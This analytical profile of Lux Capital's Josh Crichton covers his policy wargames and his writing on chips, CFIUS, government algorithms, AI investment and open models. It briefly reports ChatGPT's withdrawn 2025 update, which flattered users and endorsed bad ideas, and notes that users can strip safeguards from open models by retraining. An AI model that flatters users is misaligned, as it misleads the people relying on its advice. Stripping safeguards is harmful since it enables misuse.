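Crichton has noticed that technologists tend to start by cooperating and become more competitive as they pursue their own goals, while politicians and officials in Washington start by fighting, find that nobody can succeed that way, and begin to make deals. When he mixes the two groups, the technologists feel betrayed early on and no longer trust the politicians by the time the politicians want to cooperate.

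This is an anecdote from the man who designed and hosted the games. He has given no counts, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as whether the players already knew one another. The Washington pattern is more surprising than the technologists' behaviour, which is roughly what game theory would predict, because nobody has to live with the consequences of a betrayal in the last round.

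Crichton told OSV that he can teach a person more in two hours than they would learn from a book that takes eight hours to read. Lux has published no comparison of players with readers, and research on similar methods suggests an advantage much smaller than a fourfold gain in speed. In a 2011 review of computer-based simulation games in *Personnel Psychology*, Traci Sitzmann found that trainees who used them scored 11 percent higher on factual knowledge than comparison groups and 9 percent higher on retention. They did worse than the comparison group when that group was also learning actively, and Sitzmann found strong signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. A live negotiation differs from a computer game, so these figures don't transfer exactly.

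Crichton's earlier account of the games is easier to defend. In January 2023 he wrote that players gain intuition about the trade-offs from a wargame, which isn't meant to convey statistics or recommendations. Someone who has played the chief executive may well remember why the repairs never happened, but won't necessarily know how fast Norfolk is sinking. Crichton himself drew on Michael Klare's book about the Pentagon and climate change and Michael Fabey's book about shipyard workers when he designed Hampton.

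O'Shaughnessy also asked him whether the games had affected what Lux invests in. Crichton said he didn't know if they had changed investments so much as improved people's decisions under uncertainty. He thought the Lux team had become better at asking what evidence would change their minds, but he gave no example of a company Lux had backed or turned down as a result. Lux can still benefit from the games, because founders, generals and members of Congress spend an evening with its staff, and some of those founders will later need an investor.

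## How he came to write about AI and geopolitics

Crichton was writing about technology and national power long before he designed games about them. In 2014, he wrote about the growing split between the American and Chinese internets in his TechCrunch column from Seoul. China blocked Google, Facebook and Twitter, while Baidu, Tencent and Weibo grew in the protected market, so a company that succeeded on one side often couldn't operate on the other. South Korea was a good place to watch the split because it is an American ally that sells many chips to China.

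### Chips and foreign money

As a TechCrunch editor, Crichton covered US-China relations, and his CV lists long pieces on CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The committee, which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It can attach conditions to a deal or recommend that the president block it. In March 2018, President Trump stopped Broadcom, then a Singapore company, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm. Officials feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research and leave the next generation of mobile networks to China's Huawei.

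The subject suited a former venture capitalist. Until 2018 the committee could review only deals that might give a foreign buyer control, and venture investors usually buy stakes too small for that. A law passed that August extended its powers to some minority stakes in companies that handle critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A startup with a Chinese investor on its board might now have to answer questions from the Treasury. Data could raise as much concern as chips. In 2019 the committee pressed a Chinese company, Kunlun, to sell the gay dating app Grindr.

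Crichton also covered Intel. In an interview released on October 24, 2024, on OSV's podcast, Infinite Loops, he said that the company had the talent and technology to recover, but that its leaders couldn't take five years away from the stock market to do the work. Less than six weeks later, Intel's board pushed out its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, who was less than four years into an expensive turnaround.

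That was a good call, though impatient shareholders can't be the whole explanation. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that overtook Intel in chipmaking, also has public shareholders, who have put up with enormous spending on factories for decades. Intel had fallen years behind its own manufacturing schedule before Gelsinger took over.

### American power

At Lux, Crichton wrote more about what the United States could still do for itself. According to Lux Capital, he asked in a July 2022 newsletter, "Dissonant Loops", why governments had so little capacity to respond to current crises. The newsletters Lux Capital published under his name in June and July 2024 included "Protecting America's Economic Security", "America's reindustrialization dilemma" and "America's mollycoddled industries".

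He made a more testable argument in January 2024, when Lux led a $30 million first round for Tokyo's Sakana AI. He forecast in Lux Capital's *DC, Japan, and Space* that America would almost certainly dominate the next generation of AI, but would not have a monopoly on its successes. He expected it to dominate because it had most of the best companies, unmatched universities and a dense concentration of talent. But people who live close together watch the same presentations at the same conferences, and may all settle on one approach. A lab separated from them by distance, language or academic culture can keep working on an idea that people in Silicon Valley have dismissed, and might turn out to be right.

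A year later the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model at the level of GPT-4 for $5.6 million, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts. The figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, but the model was good and technology shares plunged. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models were still American, while the best downloadable ones were Chinese and some months behind. So Crichton's forecast has held up well, except that he had the wrong country in mind. He had written in the same essay that China was slowing its own economy and that the rest of Asia was at least as competitive.

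Crichton's essay did not discuss US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, but his reasoning about barriers has an awkward implication for them. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the restrictions may be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers there have learned to do more with less computing power. If so, the United States itself built one of Crichton's protective barriers. RAND disagreed that the controls had backfired and should be dropped, and called for smarter ones. Chips still matter when methods become more efficient, since a lab with the same method and more chips should still do better.

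Early in 2025 he discussed a broader version of the problem with Laurence Pevsner in a podcast episode from Lux Capital (2025). Their subject was the global commons, the places and systems that everyone can use and no country owns, such as the high seas and outer space. Crichton said the commons were shrinking as private owners closed off things that had been open and everyone else had to pay for protection in places that had been safe. Ships needed new equipment in the Red Sea, and companies needed expensive defences against hackers. He said this was an opportunity for firms that sell security but a loss for the public. He also said the United States benefits more than any other country from open commons, so their decline reduces American power.

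Crichton's example of private ownership was OpenAI, which began as an open research lab. By then, he said, it published nothing about its models and had officially stopped being a nonprofit. Saying it published nothing was too strong, although OpenAI had stopped explaining how it trained its best models. He was also premature about its nonprofit status, since OpenAI had only announced a plan to restructure, and its nonprofit kept formal control when the restructuring finished in October 2025. Meanwhile, DeepSeek was giving its models away, so one part of the AI commons was growing. Crichton also overstated America's decline by putting its 1945 share of the world economy, or at least of manufacturing, at perhaps 80 percent. The usual estimates are closer to half.

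### Two games about AI

At Lux, Crichton treated AI mostly as a problem for institutions. In March 2023, he and his colleague Grace Isford recorded their first impressions of GPT-4 in an episode dated the day after OpenAI released it. Two of his first four riskgames dealt with AI, although he wrote in Lux Capital's April 2024 launch essay that AI was other people's obsession rather than the firm's.

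No Man's Land is a game about how the Pentagon buys AI, which Lux ran with Mike Bloomberg's team at Bloomberg's headquarters. Crichton had generals and admirals run young startups that needed to grow exponentially, while technology executives negotiated the Pentagon's annual budget. Outside the game, the two groups often frustrate each other. A startup may have enough cash for 18 months, while a new military programme can wait longer than that for funding from Congress. Crichton said each side corrected the other's mistakes, and he thought the laughter turned into education and then empathy.

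A general who has spent an evening trying to keep a startup in business in a game may understand why the present system fails, and may also be quicker to buy from a company like Anduril. Neither effect settles which military decisions AI should make. One player, in the role of a fictional president named Chuck Branner, demanded more automation across government and national security.

The other game, DeepFaked and DeepSixed?, is about deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, in the 2024 presidential election. That January, voters in New Hampshire had already received calls imitating Joe Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the primary. Lux developed the event with Sam Englebardt of the investment firm Galaxy Interactive and with TheFuture.us, an organisation run by Miles Taylor and Evan Burfield. The players included state election officials, technology executives and people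 from civil society.

Crichton told OSV that 54 people played at once, each group looking for different threats. He wanted them to find out how hard it is for people from business, intelligence and think tanks to work together when they don't see each other day to day. He said classic game theory, with two or three parties and a few choices, couldn't give them that experience. One player might notice a fake video without knowing which official could act on it, and by the time they found each other, the video would have spread.

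Lux ran the game again in Washington about a week before the election. Senator Mark Warner, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, chose to play a comedian. Mike Sexton, an AI adviser at Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, drew the role of secretary of state. He told the story about six months later in Lux Capital's *Finding a Third Way on the AI singularity*.

Crichton's game tested coordination and did not forecast the result of the 2024 election, so it is a weak objection that no deepfake is known to have decided that election. A better objection is that 54 people with unfamiliar roles and a few hours to play were bound to coordinate badly. Real election officials have telephone numbers, procedures and colleagues they have known for years. To show that those are inadequate, Crichton would need to compare the players with people using their real procedures.

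### Algorithms in government

When Crichton joined the free-market Manhattan Institute as a fellow in early 2024, he said he would work on economic growth and progress in science and technology, "what I do every day already". The fellowship let him write for *City Journal*, the institute's magazine. In his first feature there, he attacked three policies he thought were slowing the technology industry's recovery: a tax change that made companies spread their deductions for research over several years, tougher antitrust enforcement, and new disclosure rules for private investment funds.

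A federal court threw out the fund rules in June 2024, and Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025. All three policies affected venture firms or the startups they own, so Crichton's views on these issues closely matched his employer's interests.

He made his fullest case about AI policy that summer, in City Journal's *United States of Algorithms*. Competition forces private companies to be quick, so they use algorithms to approve mortgages and sort job applications. Government has no competitors, and more than a million people were waiting for decisions on disability benefits, while a passport took six to eight weeks. In Crichton's account, agencies have usually automated only when work overwhelmed them. The post office, for example, bought machines to read addresses in the 1960s because there was too much mail to sort by hand.

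Crichton wanted software to do much of the first reading. Green card applicants now mail in documents that can run to hundreds of pages, and may wait a year for an examiner to open them. Software could check each document as the applicant uploads it, stop requesting documents once it had enough, and then approve the case conditionally or send it to a person. He also suggested, more tentatively, that AI could do the first review of small claims court cases, of which New York City alone receives more than 40,000 a year.

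Crichton argued that liberal democracies should apply the same due process to algorithms that they apply to fallible officials, including the right to appeal. He agreed with the usual objection that nobody can see how a large AI model reaches a decision, but answered that nobody can see inside an immigration examiner's head either. A second program might also check a model's reasoning, though he admitted that research on explaining AI decisions had produced limited results. Agencies could instead choose a simpler model, giving up a little accuracy so that people could understand it.

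Crichton featured two critics. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that poor people leave more data when they claim benefits or live in heavily policed areas, that agencies use the data to single them out, and that the extra scrutiny produces more data. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, told him on a 2023 podcast that chatbots were unreliable and that their bad advice would soon kill somebody. Crichton called that an extreme scenario. Families have since sued AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots.

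He replied to both that algorithms have serious flaws and people have at least as many. He pointed to Waymo's data, which showed its driverless cars crashing less often per mile than human drivers. But an agency's wrong decisions on disability claims are much harder to identify than crashes, so an algorithm could be worse than the staff it replaced for years before anyone could prove it.

An examiner who misunderstands a rule harms only the people whose applications they handle, but software applies the same mistake to everyone. Crichton wrote that companies often skimp on due process because it is costly and that government "cannot act so cavalierly", but the Australian government did. From about 2015 to 2019 it used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The calculation was simple averaging that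 anybody could follow, and people had a right to appeal, but neither transparency nor due process stopped the scheme quickly.

He sounded more cautious on a City Journal podcast in October 2024, where he called himself "a bleary-eyed skeptic" and said governments should introduce these systems very slowly. He had in mind jobs like checking birth certificates, and said he did not mean letting AI make a mayor's decisions, as a man who had just run for mayor in Wyoming had promised. He was less careful with his numbers, saying a passport could take six months and a security clearance 14 or 15 months, while his essay gives six to eight weeks and 170 days. The longer waits made his case look stronger, though some of the gap may come from different kinds of application.

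Government staff were already using AI without waiting for reform. In mid-2025 Crichton said that at a military base in the South, half the generals and admirals in the room had raised their hands when asked if they used ChatGPT at work. He doubted that the Pentagon had approved it. That October he gave a talk at New York University, *Code and Country* (Adam Smith Society, 2025), about AI's effect on political debate, policymaking and productivity.

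### Investors and office etiquette

Crichton explains the surge in AI investment much as he explains the behaviour of his players. He told OSV in October 2024 to look at asset allocators, who decide how pension funds and other large investors divide their money. An allocator who already has a lot in cryptocurrency or biotechnology sees AI expanding and wants a share of it, without caring much which companies provide it. When enough allocators do this at once, $100 billion can enter a market that had attracted little a year or two earlier.

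This explains why investment can grow faster than the number of good companies, but it explains less about the largest sums. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent more than $200 billion on capital projects in 2024, much of it on data centres. They paid largely from their own profits, and their customers were asking for more computing power than they could supply. Allocators following a fashion would have behaved the same way whether or not AI worked, so an investor can't use their incentives to judge whether the price is too high.

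In the same interview he suggested using AI to point out flaws that people in meetings don't mention because nobody likes the colleague who objects to everything. He thought this could be "a huge unlock", especially in large bureaucracies. He compared it with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which improved by playing against itself millions of times. Organisations have no similar loop, he said, because people are too polite to criticise each other. AI already coached individual salespeople on their calls, but he had not seen it do the same for a whole group.

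The comparison leaves out that AlphaGo could learn from those games because the rules of Go determine who won. A company that rejects a plan rarely finds out what would have happened otherwise. Chatbots also learn a kind of etiquette, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. A manager can still ask for the strongest case against a plan, as O'Shaughnessy said he did, but has to want to hear it. Crichton had allowed for some of this by saying that AI didn't understand etiquette "as of today".

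Crichton once gave his weekly column over to Isford for a piece on AI and New York's economy, *The Great Talent Dividend and NYC's AI Opportunity*. She argued that AI companies should take advantage of the opportunity in the city and noted that most of Lux's AI companies have their headquarters there. Crichton introduced her argument as excellent.

### Open models and catastrophic risk

The mid-2025 conversation with Sexton is the best guide to what Crichton thinks about AI safety, as long as his views aren't confused with Sexton's or Pevsner's. Sexton believed that the singularity, the point at which AI changes society irreversibly, might already have passed almost unnoticed. He wanted Democrats to reject a pause in AI development and focus on existing harms, such as deepfake pornography. Pevsner suggested that people worried less about doom because the models were making so much money.

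Crichton was most definite about open models, whose files anyone can download and run. He said some people in Washington wanted models to be open only to approved American scientists, which he thought was impossible because anyone who has the files can copy them. His "good enough" thesis is that an open model may trail the best paid model but still handle most jobs, and that a business will often prefer it because it is free to use and adapt. He agreed with the libertarian right that giving such models away benefits humanity, and he wanted left and right to work together on it.

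The same fact about copying supports the main argument against him. A developer can't recall an open model if someone finds that it helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and users can strip out its safeguards with further training. Crichton acknowledged that open models conflict with almost everything the Pentagon and the National Security Council want. He described a "delicate dance" between growth and security and said he didn't know where it would end. Sexton argued that security is precisely why America needs the best open models, because otherwise people will build on censored Chinese ones. Crichton did not adopt that argument.

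He was vaguer about catastrophic risk. He said existential risks still exist and that he was "sensitive to the idea of super intelligence", but he described this as an idea he could understand rather than one he deeply believed. He thought more computing power might eventually produce superintelligence, and that the worry would grow once AI controlled robots. He gave no probability and took no clear position on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

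He was clearer about the politics. He said that people who feared extinction from AI had held great influence in Congress two or three years earlier. In his account, they lost it because the industry lobbied against basing policy on the worst case, and because no disaster came and ordinary users found the products amazing. That was a fair description of Washington in mid-2025, but a few years without a disaster are weak evidence about systems that nobody had yet built. By late 2026 governments and the AI companies themselves were arguing about superintelligence again.
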